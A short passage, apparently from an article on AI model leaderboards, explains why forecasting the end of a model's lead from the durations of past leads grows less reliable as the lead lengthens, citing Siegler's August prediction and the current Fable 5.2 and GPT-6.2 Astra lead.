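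The method gets less reliable the longer a lead lasts, because fewer past leads lasted long enough to compare. When Siegler wrote on 19 August, only two earlier leads had lasted that long, and their lengths of 96 and 104 days gave predicted dates of 13 and 21 September. The change came more than a week before the earlier date. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are still in front in mid-January, that alone won't be a sign of a slowdown, since three of the 13 leads lasted 85 days or more. The wait would be longer than any finished lead since GPT-4 only after 21 February.
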